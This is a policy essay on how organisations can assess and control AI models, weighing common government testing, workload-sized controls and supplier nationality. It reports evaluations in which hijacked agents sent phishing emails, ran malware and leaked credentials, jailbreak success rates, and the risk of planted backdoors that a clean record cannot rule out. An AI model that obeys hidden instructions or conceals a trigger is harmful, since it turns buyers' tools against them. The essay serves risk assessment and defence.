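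Scale kept the questions away from the models, because models learn widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has taken the same precaution with a new platform that grades models on exclusive data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fully check the test and have to trust the people who run it.

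That trust is under strain. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, the proposal has a serious problem because it depends on published results and its main tester isn't publishing any.

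*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that delay has more to do with politics than with technical difficulty. Its author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. American and British testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. *Red Lines* recommends that assessments of advanced Chinese models be completed within 72 hours of release. A team can run a prepared set of attacks in that time, but it can't search thoroughly for a hidden trigger.

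The author estimates that a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, but gives no breakdown. Estimates of CAISI's current budget range from $10 million, in a letter from members of Congress titled *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), to Sexton's $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million and reports that the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, which would cover the analysis of advanced Chinese models among other work. The proposal would therefore cost four to six times the current budget and about twice the administration's request. That is hardly extravagant, though, given that Associated Press reports that CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times CAISI's $10 million.

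Congress may decide to spend more. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

New York has started its own programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. That gap should matter less for open-weight models.

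### What a cloud catalogue has checked

Many buyers first see a model in a cloud company's catalogue, listed with hundreds of others under a familiar brand. They can easily assume that the company has tested every model it lists.

Microsoft has not evaluated the vast majority of the more than 1,900 models in its catalogue. Its *Safety evaluations transparency note* says that the company has evaluated the models it sells directly through Azure, its cloud service, but that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The unevaluated models include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face or the hosting company Fireworks AI. Microsoft describes them as typically validated by their own providers.

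*Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft correctly but goes too far in treating Chinese open-weight models as a group as unevaluated. Microsoft lists DeepSeek among the collections it sells directly, and Savage (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry*, announced an earlier Moonshot model on the same terms. Kimi K3 is instead offered through Fireworks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). Microsoft therefore claims to have evaluated one of Moonshot's models, but makes no such claim for Moonshot's newer one or for Anthropic's Claude. The difference depends on who sells the model, not on nationality.

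Microsoft tells customers to run their own evaluations whichever kind of model they choose. It offers a tool in which one AI model attacks the customer's application and another checks the answers for hateful, sexual or violent content, jailbreaks and similar faults, but the tool doesn't search for backdoors. It works best in English, and Microsoft warns that it can't replace people who attack the application by hand with its particular users and purpose in mind.

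*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes applying the new standard first to cloud companies, coding platforms and sellers of business software. This is probably the article's best practical idea, because a few intermediaries supply very many buyers. Starting with them would also reveal some commercial arrangements. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, and its customers may never see the terms.

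### The precedent of Common Criteria

Governments have tried a shared test before with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor first writes a document called a Security Target. According to QIMA's *FAQs*, this document specifies the product's version and configuration, the security functions to assess, the threats, and the environment in which the vendor assumes people will use the product. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate.

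The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels. At the first, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as its documentation describes. At the fourth, it also examines the design and some of the source code, and the seventh requires mathematical proof about the design. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. Countries in the scheme generally recognise each other's certificates only up to the second level. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition can extend to the fourth level if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group of experts has written for one type of product.

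A certificate doesn't carry over to a new version or to settings the laboratory never examined. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000, but it wasn't certified until October 2002, a year after Windows XP had gone on sale. The evaluation also assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, although hostile people might reach a machine on the internet.

Critics complain about this kind of delay, and about laboratory fees and paperwork, which burden small vendors most. The product documentation *Common Criteria Evaluation* acknowledges that a version can be out of date by the time its certificate arrives. It presents the collaborative profiles as the scheme's response, which narrow evaluation to requirements that laboratories can test repeatedly.

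These difficulties would be worse for AI models. A useful certificate would have to identify the exact weights, the system prompt, the serving software and any compression, since a change to any of them can alter the outputs. A cloud company that compresses the weights to save memory runs a configuration the laboratory didn't test. Common Criteria certificates stay on the official list for five years, far longer than the overlap between model versions that the GSA's draft clause sought.

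### A floor for buyers to build on

The main objection to a common test is that a certificate for a general model doesn't cover the buyer's data or tools. Suppose a model passes because it obeys only 2 percent of hidden instructions. If one buyer uses it in a chatbot with no tools, a successful attack produces some bad text. If another buyer uses it to pay invoices, a successful attack could lose them a lot of money, and an attacker can send fifty invoices with a different instruction in each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

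A general certificate is weakest for models that act through tools. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Checking that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Supporters can reply that the common test is meant as a minimum standard. It would save each buyer from repeating the same basic checks, and would give a small town or clinic with no testers some evidence it couldn't have produced itself. Buyers with more at stake could then spend their own money on the questions that only they can answer. This is a good reply, because sharing a test saves money only on questions that have the same answer for every buyer.

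Approving any model that passes a common test requires people to treat a pass as a minimum. *Regulate, Don't Ban* accepts that passing wouldn't guarantee safety. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says a passing model "would be considered safe", which encourages a busy purchasing officer to skip further checks. A single pass mark is also hard to set, because one strict enough for a payment system would exclude cheaper models from harmless work, and one loose enough for harmless work would give the buyer of a payment system very little information.

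## The case for sizing controls to the workload

A buyer can set stricter requirements for uses where a model's mistakes would do more harm, instead of choosing a single pass mark. A bad summary of a public report wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but a bad payroll instruction could cost every employee a month's wages.

Under this approach, the buyer initially trusts no supplier, however well known, and approves each model for one workload at a time. For example, a model approved to sort incoming mail needs separate approval to write the replies.

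The danger from a model depends on how likely it is to fail or act against the buyer, and on how much harm would follow. The buyer rarely has a good estimate of the likelihood, because a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor. It usually has a much better idea of the harm, because it chose the model's data and tools. Suppose a town council lets a model pay suppliers from an account with a bank-enforced daily limit of $2,000, and a clerk checks the account every morning. The council may have no idea whether the chance of sabotage is one in ten or one in a million, but it knows the model can't spend more than $2,000 between checks.

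This works less well when the council can't set a useful limit. If it wants the model to pay a $3 million construction bill, it has to grant a permission that is itself dangerous, so it must again ask how likely the model is to misuse that permission. Test results and evidence about suppliers therefore matter more as the possible harm grows.

### Older rules that sort by harm

The US government has sorted its computer systems by potential harm for more than twenty years. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, federal agencies separately rate the harm that would result if outsiders saw a system's information, if someone altered it, and if staff couldn't reach it. A low rating means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. A moderate rating means serious harm, which can include injuries that don't threaten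 life. A high rating means severe or catastrophic harm, such as deaths or the loss of one of an agency's main functions.

Most systems hold several types of information, so for each kind of loss the agency uses the highest rating that any type receives. NIST calls this the high-water mark and gives the example of a control system that distributes electric power to a military base. Its sensor readings need no secrecy, but false or missing readings could do great harm. Its administrative records are rated low for every kind of loss. The system is therefore rated high for alteration and loss of access, and low for disclosure. The managers then raise the disclosure rating to moderate, because a leak could reveal how the control system works.

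NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) again takes the highest of the three ratings as the overall level, on the grounds that one kind of breach usually leads to others. An intruder who can alter a password file, for instance, can soon read everything else. The overall level determines which of three sets of controls the agency must start from, and the power system gets the strictest. NIST also publishes a set of privacy controls for systems at every level, so some duties remain the same even when the stakes are lower.

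FIPS 199 ratings don't depend on who made the software, which suits the zero-trust view. But to keep the procedure simple, NIST had agencies rate the information on a system and not the programs, assuming that the information's rating would cover the worst that could happen. That assumption can fail for an AI agent that reads only public web pages but can send email from the agency director's account. Its information rates low for secrecy, yet a forged instruction from the director could do a great deal of damage.

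Federal AI policy comes closer to the problem by basing controls on decisions. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), requires risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. PolicyRisk, an online reference site, listed the memorandum as in force as of May 2026, after the deadline for agencies to document their compliance had passed.

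For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, and monitor the system afterwards. It must also train the operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. An agency that can't see the model's weights may test it by sending queries and observing the outputs. If a use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop it.

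Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the requirements merely by having an employee approve each output. But small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the same official can waive a requirement in writing for a particular system. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and review it if the context changes significantly.

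FedScoop notes that the high-impact category resembles the "rights-impacting" one in the Biden administration's guidance, so this way of sorting has continued under a new president. The same memorandum also directs agencies to maximise their use of AI products made in the United States. A buyer can follow that preference and still size controls to the use.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sorts most systems by intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. A company could build a benefits system and a spam filter on the same model, and only the benefits system would count as high-risk. But the Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. This partly supports the case for a common test, since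 a few dangers are present in every use of a model.

### The Custody Envelope Threshold

None of these rules specifies how carefully a buyer should handle a downloaded model file. In June 2026, Brandes proposed the Custody Envelope Threshold as an answer. It applies to anything an organisation brings in from outside and runs on its own systems, from code libraries to model weights. The organisation scores one artifact in one use from 0 to 3 on each of four scales.

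| Score | Authority: what the artifact can do | Identity: how firmly the buyer has fixed which artifact it is | Ingress: how it enters | Revocation: how well the buyer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because it doesn't run | A moving target, such as "latest" | Straight from the public internet | The buyer can't reliably find it or block it |
| 1 | Runs in a developer or test setting, without sensitive credentials or effects on live systems | A name whose contents can change | A developer fetches it after informal checks | Staff remove it by hand from places they know about |
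| 2 | Runs in build systems, staff computers or other controlled settings, with access to source code or limited secrets | A fixed version or file hash | Through an internal store or approved catalogue | A central team can block or replace it |
| 3 | Can affect live services, cloud resources, credentials or regulated work | A fixed version backed by signatures, origin records or enforced policy | Only through a governed process with scanning, approval and logs | A central team can find every use, stop it quickly and document that it did |

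The organisation may admit the artifact directly if the scores for identity (I), ingress (G) and revocation (R) are each at least as high as the score for authority (A), or min(I, G, R) ≥ A.

Brandes uses the lowest score because strength on one scale doesn't make up for weakness on another. Suppose an artifact scores 3 for identity, 3 for ingress and 0 for revocation. The average is 2, which would look good enough for a build system. But if the artifact turned out to be malicious, the organisation would have no reliable way to find its copies.

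An organisation whose artifact fails the rule can raise the low score, reduce the artifact's authority, or bring it in under a different arrangement. The arrangements Brandes lists include routing the artifact through an internal store, allowing it only on conditions such as a fixed version and fewer permissions, using it through a cloud provider that supplies the missing checks, and maintaining a copy in-house. If none of these is worth the trouble, the organisation can confine the artifact to experiments or reject it.

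The choice depends partly on how much local knowledge safe use requires. Brandes illustrates this with Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems automatically. A Terraform plug-in that connects to a cloud service can create or destroy servers, but it works the same way for every customer, so signatures and controlled copies do much to make it safe. A Terraform template that lays out a network may have less direct power, but it contains assumptions about who should have access to what, so an organisation often has to rewrite it. He predicts that closely scrutinised institutions will rely on a cloud provider's catalogue for any open model that needs its own code to run in a live service.

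Brandes is an independent researcher and the sole author of this preprint. He also predicts that organisations will move towards his rule as auditors, customers and regulators examine them more closely. He has registered a plan to test the framework on 40 to 60 cases, but had scored none when he registered it. He also examined servers that connect models to tools, which were not among the six types of artifact he used to develop the framework. He found that suppliers had begun to offer the catalogues and gateways that his theory predicts, but he acknowledges that this doesn't show that institutions have converged on using them.

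Developers often download a script and run it at once by pasting in a command copied from a website. This gives the script high authority with almost no checks, which is awkward for the prediction. Brandes replies that developers' habits differ from what a closely scrutinised institution permits in its important systems. To keep him from deciding afterwards which institutions count, his plan requires researchers to score the level of scrutiny before they look at the outcome.

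A buyer can use the rule without believing the prediction, provided it remembers that Brandes excludes both model behaviour and hosted services. A model with a planted backdoor could score 3 for identity, ingress and revocation. The organisation would then know which model it had, how it had arrived and how to remove it, but the scores would not reveal the backdoor.

### One model in three workloads

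Suppose a government agency downloads an open-weight model that three teams want to use. The agency scores 2 on identity because it records the exact version and file hash, and 2 on ingress because it distributes the model through an internal store. It scores only 1 on revocation because nobody keeps a central list of where the model runs and staff have to delete copies by hand.

| Workload | Authority | Identity | Ingress | Revocation | Result |
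|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising public documents offline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| Helping programmers inside the build system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fails on revocation |
| Changing people's benefit records | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fails on all three |

The summaries pass with no margin. The authority score is 1 only while the model runs on a test machine with no sensitive credentials and no connection to live services. If the agency started publishing the summaries automatically on its website, the authority score would go up and the model would fail.

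The coding assistant works inside the build system, which turns source code into finished software. If the assistant turned out to insert flawed code, the agency would have to search its projects one by one to find where programmers had used it. If the agency could block the model and rebuild the affected software centrally, revocation would rise to 2, which would be enough. But if the assistant could also release software to the public, its authority would be 3, and a revocation of 2 would no longer be enough.

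The benefits agent needs improvement on every scale. A buyer should be careful here with Brandes's procedure for predicting how an institution will respond, because it uses only the lowest score, which in this case is revocation. If an agency raised only revocation, to 3, identity and ingress would still be at 2 and the model would still fail.

The agency could instead reduce the agent's authority by having it draft changes for a caseworker to enter, then add permissions in stages. How far this would lower the score is debatable, because the drafts would still affect regulated work and a busy caseworker might accept nearly all of them. Under OMB's definition, the use would remain high-impact if the drafts were a principal basis for the decisions.

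The example also shows three things the scales don't measure, of which data sensitivity is the most serious. The same model on that isolated test machine could summarise patients' psychiatric records and still score 1 for authority, because it has no sensitive credentials and affects no live system. FIPS 199 would account for this through its rating for disclosure. An agency could sensibly use both schemes and follow whichever requires stricter controls.

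The scales also leave out whether anyone can undo the harm. At the top revocation score, the agency can stop the benefits agent everywhere within minutes and change every password it held, but this won't return a home to a tenant who lost it after the agent cancelled a payment and the rent went unpaid. A wrong postal address is much easier to correct, yet cancelling a payment and changing an address both have an authority score of 3.

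The number of people affected also matters. If a fault took five days to appear, an agent that handles 3,000 records a day could damage 15,000 before anyone noticed. If the agency limited the agent to 50 records a day, the same fault could damage 250. The authority score would be 3 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the daily limit, which is one of the cheapest protections available.

### Whether a model can earn more freedom

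Supporters of sizing controls to the workload disagree about what to do after a model has worked well for a while. Some would relax the controls as evidence accumulates. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for the university's staff, recommends a modest version of this approach. Under it, staff first run a model in an isolated environment with test data and no production credentials, and treat that environment as hostile until they have validated the model's behaviour. They then give the model only the access its job requires.

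The checklist is meant to keep controls proportionate, but it ends with three questions that apply to every model. One is whether the buyer can trace the model's origin and training data, and staff must not proceed unless the answer is yes. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most open-weight models from even harmless uses, because developers rarely release their training data. A checklist matched to the workload would require less of a model that sorts public documents than of one that handles student records.

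An engineering consultant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies, is more explicit about relaxing controls. He believes humans should approve the system's actions at first. As confidence grows, he would "incrementally release the human" and let people supervise from further away.

Other interviewees would never relax their controls. The government interviewee who isolates his model and masks its data calls his rule "zero trust LLM", and it still applies after the model has behaved well for a year. A telecoms architect in the same study wants one AI system to produce work and another to check it, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own code. An interviewee in business software said, "I don't trust AI at all," and relies on human checks and other barriers around the model.

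There is a good argument for this refusal. A sabotaged model can perform as well as an honest one for a thousand days, so a good record doesn't show which one a buyer has. But a model that never receives a citizen's name can't leak it, sabotaged or not. Software that removes names before the text reaches the model also keeps working when the supplier releases a new version.

Permanent containment is harder to apply when the task requires access that could cause harm. The government can replace the name on a benefits record with a code, but an agent doing the job must still be able to change that record. A second model that checks the first is not inherently more trustworthy, and two models with similar training may make the same mistake. People who rely on architecture alone therefore still trust the masking software, the checking system and the staff who configured them. That trust may be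 justified, since a short masking program is much easier to inspect than a model's billions of weights.

Each side is right about a different kind of failure. If the benefits agent has handled 10,000 ordinary cases correctly, the agency has decent evidence that the agent will do the same on similar cases, and could reasonably check fewer of them by hand. But the agency has learned almost nothing about whether the agent has a planted trigger, so it has no reason to remove the daily limit.

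*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* suggests that trouble comes from a mismatch between what an organisation lets AI do and its ability to test, contain and supervise it. This hypothesis covers both approaches, in that too much authority would create danger and too many controls would create pointless friction. One bank in the study required human approval and considerable containment for AI that only made suggestions. The interviewee admitted that this held the bank back, but defended it as a deliberate choice in a regulated business. The study draws on 18 interviews, mostly about software development, and presents the hypothesis as something for others to test. The interviews show that practitioners hold these views, but not that either approach prevents harm.

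### When the use outgrows its approval

The uses of a model change after an organisation approves them. For example, staff with a tool for summarising public reports start giving it confidential drafts because it is convenient. Someone connects it to a shared calendar, and later to email. No single change looks large enough to justify a new approval, but after a year the model is doing work that nobody would have approved at the start.

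The underwater consultant described a case in which engineers gave one of his vehicles more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. They relied instead on evidence from the old level of autonomy. In a later trial the vehicle, worth $5 million, went off course after the third obstacle, and an automatic cut-off stopped it. Whether through luck or preparation, the cut-off didn't depend on the part the engineers had changed.

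Most schemes of this kind try to guard against drift. OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes in the system, the data and the context of use. The University of Oxford has staff record the approved use, the version, an owner and the next review date. Under the EU AI Act, a company that repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These rules help only if somebody notices the change, and if the next review is twelve months away, a dangerous use can continue for most of a year.

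Technical limits are much better at preventing drift in a model's permissions than in the data it receives. A model can't start sending email until someone gives it access to an email account, so the organisation can require a new approval before anyone issues the credential. But an employee can paste a confidential contract into an approved summariser without asking anyone and without changing the model's permissions. Software that scans inputs for sensitive material will catch some of this, but it can easily miss a contract that contains no account numbers or obvious keywords. For a tool that hundreds of people can type into, it is safer to apply the high-water mark to the data likely to reach it, and size the controls to the most sensitive data those people handle rather than the data they promised to use.

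Controls sized to a model's use can become outdated when that use changes. Supplier bans and common tests are less exposed to this problem, because the ban still applies and the test result still stands. But neither gives the organisation a reason to notice that a harmless assistant has started handling confidential contracts.

### Many small uses of one model

An organisation can also judge the risk of each use correctly but misjudge the total risk. For example, a company might have 400 minor uses of AI, each with a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year, and each failure might cost $5,000 to fix. The company should expect about four failures a year, at a total cost of $20,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten in a year is roughly 0.3 percent.

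Now suppose that all 400 uses run on the same model and fail together because of a backdoor or a faulty update. With the same 1 percent chance, the expected cost is still $20,000 a year, but a year in which the model fails costs $2 million. An assessor who looks at one use at a time sees a potential loss of $5,000 in both situations and assigns the same light controls. The harm could exceed $2 million, because a company can manage without one minor tool much more easily than without all of them.

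Ordinary software has already failed in this way. Brandes cites the attack on changed-files, a free add-on that many programmers used in their automated builds. They referred to it by version labels that its maintainers could move. Attackers moved the labels to a malicious version, which exposed passwords and other secrets across many projects. Few of those projects would have considered a tool for listing changed files a serious risk. Programmers who had fixed the exact version would have avoided the change.

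Staying on a fixed version protects against a bad update but not against a fault that was there from the start. Brandes describes how container images, ready-made bundles on which programmers build other software, spread through an organisation as teams copy them into their own products and forget about them. When someone finds a flaw in an image, every product built on it needs rebuilding. Open-weight models and their altered copies can spread in much the same way.

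A buyer can address part of this problem by scoring its uses together as well as individually. The company in the example should ask what it would lose if the model failed everywhere at once, and base its revocation requirement on the answer. For 400 uses of one model, that probably means a central list and switch, even though no single use would justify the expense. The company could also move some of the work to a second model, after checking that it isn't a renamed derivative of the first.

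But no buyer can see how many other organisations depend on the same model. If 10,000 companies each sensibly decide to use it for minor tasks, a single backdoor could disrupt all of them on the same day, even if each company's controls looked adequate for its own use. This is a fair point in favour of both exclusion and public testing, because only a government or a very large intermediary is in a position to address the combined risk.

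### The judgement inside the scores

Critics of scoring schemes complain that numbers make guesses look like measurements. This is partly true of Brandes's rule, because it compares scores from different scales. A revocation score of 2 is better than a score of 1, but the scales don't establish that level 2 revocation is the right match for level 2 authority. If Brandes had numbered the revocation levels from 1 to 4, their order would be the same, but the coding assistant in the example would pass. The result depends on how he lined up the scales, which is a judgement about how much control each kind of power needs.

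Brandes acknowledges that his scales simplify complicated controls, and that an identity score and a revocation score are comparable only as rough levels of strength. Revocation alone covers finding the artifact, blocking it, rebuilding what depends on it, changing passwords and documenting the result. It is not obvious how to score an organisation that does four of these well and one badly, so two assessors might reasonably disagree. Nobody has yet published figures on how often they do. The FIPS 199 ratings have the same weakness, since one official's "serious" harm may be another's "severe".

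Judgement is unavoidable, though, and a written score gives other people something to dispute. If a team records revocation as 2, an auditor can check the score by asking the team to block the model centrally that afternoon. A manager's statement that the supplier seems reliable can't be checked this way. The scores also involve less arithmetic than critics may fear, because Brandes doesn't add or average them. The rule only sorts uses into those that pass and those that need more work.

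The people who assign the scores are a bigger worry than the arithmetic. A team that wants to use a model has a strong incentive to score the model's authority as 1 instead of 2, because lowering the score by one point can remove most of the obligations. OMB addresses this for high-impact uses by requiring a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. It also presumes that certain categories of use are high-impact, so an official who disagrees must explain why in writing. A company could easily copy these rules by having someone outside the project set the authority score before the team fills in the other three.

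## Does the supplier's country predict the risk?

A buyer who can't cap the harm a model could do needs to estimate how likely that harm is. The supplier's country might help with that estimate, and anyone can look it up for free. But people who call a Chinese model risky may have any of six worries in mind, and a buyer can remove some of them by changing where the model runs.

| Risk | What it follows | What changes if the buyer runs the weights itself |
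|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | The weights | Nothing |
| Weak resistance to misuse and prompt injection | The weights, and any filters the host puts around them | The buyer loses the host's filters but can add its own |
| Political slant | The weights, and the host's prompts and filters | The slant in the weights stays unless someone trains it out |
| Data sent abroad | The hosting | The data stays put if the machine has no route out |
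| Legal compulsion | The company | The company can no longer read the data or change the model |
| Loss of supply | The hosting, and the company for new versions | The current version keeps working |

The publisher's nationality may not show where a model's weights, and any risks in them, came from. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA. Release documents show that 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in one catalogue started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from NVIDIA's own. A buyer who records all 46 as American would know which company to sue, but would miss that 36 of them were built on another company's training. The researchers also compared how more than a thousand models respond to fixed inputs. Qwen models made up 28 percent of the closest matches to the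 Qwen-based group, but only 4 percent of the closest matches to the Llama-based group. They caution that similarity alone doesn't prove descent.

### Hijacking and misuse

Most of the public evidence on Chinese models comes from CAISI, the American testing centre. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on them since January 2025.

| Chinese models (published) | American comparators | Results other than ability and cost |
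|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Political slant |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusal of dangerous requests |
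| Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute (July 2026) | The leading American closed models | Refusal to help with cyberattacks |

Only two of the five cover hijacking, which probably matters most to a buyer who wants to connect a model to tools. None reports a search for planted backdoors.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

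The ratio for hijacking is hard to use without the rates behind it. Twelve times the American models' rate would be 6 percent if attackers hijacked those models half a percent of the time, but 60 percent if they succeeded 5 percent of the time. A buyer deciding whether to let an agent read unsolicited email needs to know which figure is closer to the actual rate.

GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, did much better ten months later. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI collected 31 publicly available attacks and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. It used practice cases to pick the most effective attack for each situation, then tried it on fresh cases. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American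 ones. The two reports don't use identical tests, so their results don't measure how much Chinese models improved. But DeepSeek's results would have been a very poor predictor of how GLM-5.2 handled the public attacks.

American models can be hijacked too. NIST reports that attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once in a contest run by CAISI, the UK institute and the security company Gray Swan. Choosing an American model therefore doesn't justify giving an agent unrestricted permissions.

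GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse was uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These failures mainly endanger the public, and a model that refuses less can even help a buyer, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the break-in.

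The choice of models to compare makes it hard to draw a conclusion about nationality from these tests. For security and misuse, CAISI tested the closed American models with their suppliers' extra filters, as the public receives them, and the Chinese models without extra filters, as a buyer would run them on its own hardware. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two products, but it mixes the effect of the country with the effect of the filters. CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers and warns that the developers' hosted services might give different results.

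To isolate the effect of origin, a tester would need to compare several Chinese and several American open-weight models of similar age and ability, all without filters. The 2025 comparators included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but one company's model can't represent a country. If Chinese models still did worse in a matched test of, say, ten models from each country, origin would be a useful warning sign.

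Cost comparisons also depend on which American model is used. In 2025 an American model matched the best DeepSeek model's results for 35 percent less, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. By May 2026 the advantage had mostly reversed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares costs only with GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per unit of text. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI also estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two. That is a good reason to distrust benchmarks that suppliers pick for themselves, a practice that is not limited to Chinese companies.

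The most recent assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared a week after the model's release and measures a different danger, the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

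The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack.

With their outer filters turned off for these tests, the American models were more capable attackers than Kimi K3. Kimi K3's own safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This should matter a great deal to a government worried about cheap tools for criminals, but a company that only wants Kimi K3 to read invoices learns almost nothing from it.

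CAISI examined these models because the White House had told it to evaluate Chinese ones. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had compared Chinese models only with American ones, so its results don't cover French or Canadian models.

Group differences can still help a buyer decide where to look first. Suppose 60 percent of Chinese models and 20 percent of American ones would fail a buyer's hijacking test. A buyer with no time to test should prefer an American model. But if the buyer does test, and a Chinese model passes while an American one fails, it would be odd to choose the American one because American models resist hijacking better as a group. After a direct test, the country matters only if it helps predict faults that the test can miss.

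### Political slant

The supplier's country predicts political slant better than it predicts other risks, because China's rules for generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. When a developer trains a model to comply, some of the slant usually remains in the weights. Just Security notes that a Chinese model running on American hardware may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre.

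CAISI's 2025 evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Even so, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in only 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

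The language matters at least as much for Kimi K2 Thinking. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. CAISI still rated the older R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and called Kimi relatively uncensored outside Chinese. These findings don't fit the claim in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found the slant deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages.

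Later training can also weaken the slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. When researchers put the same question to a model distilled from it, that model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Knowing who published the original model therefore isn't enough to predict how a model derived from it will answer.

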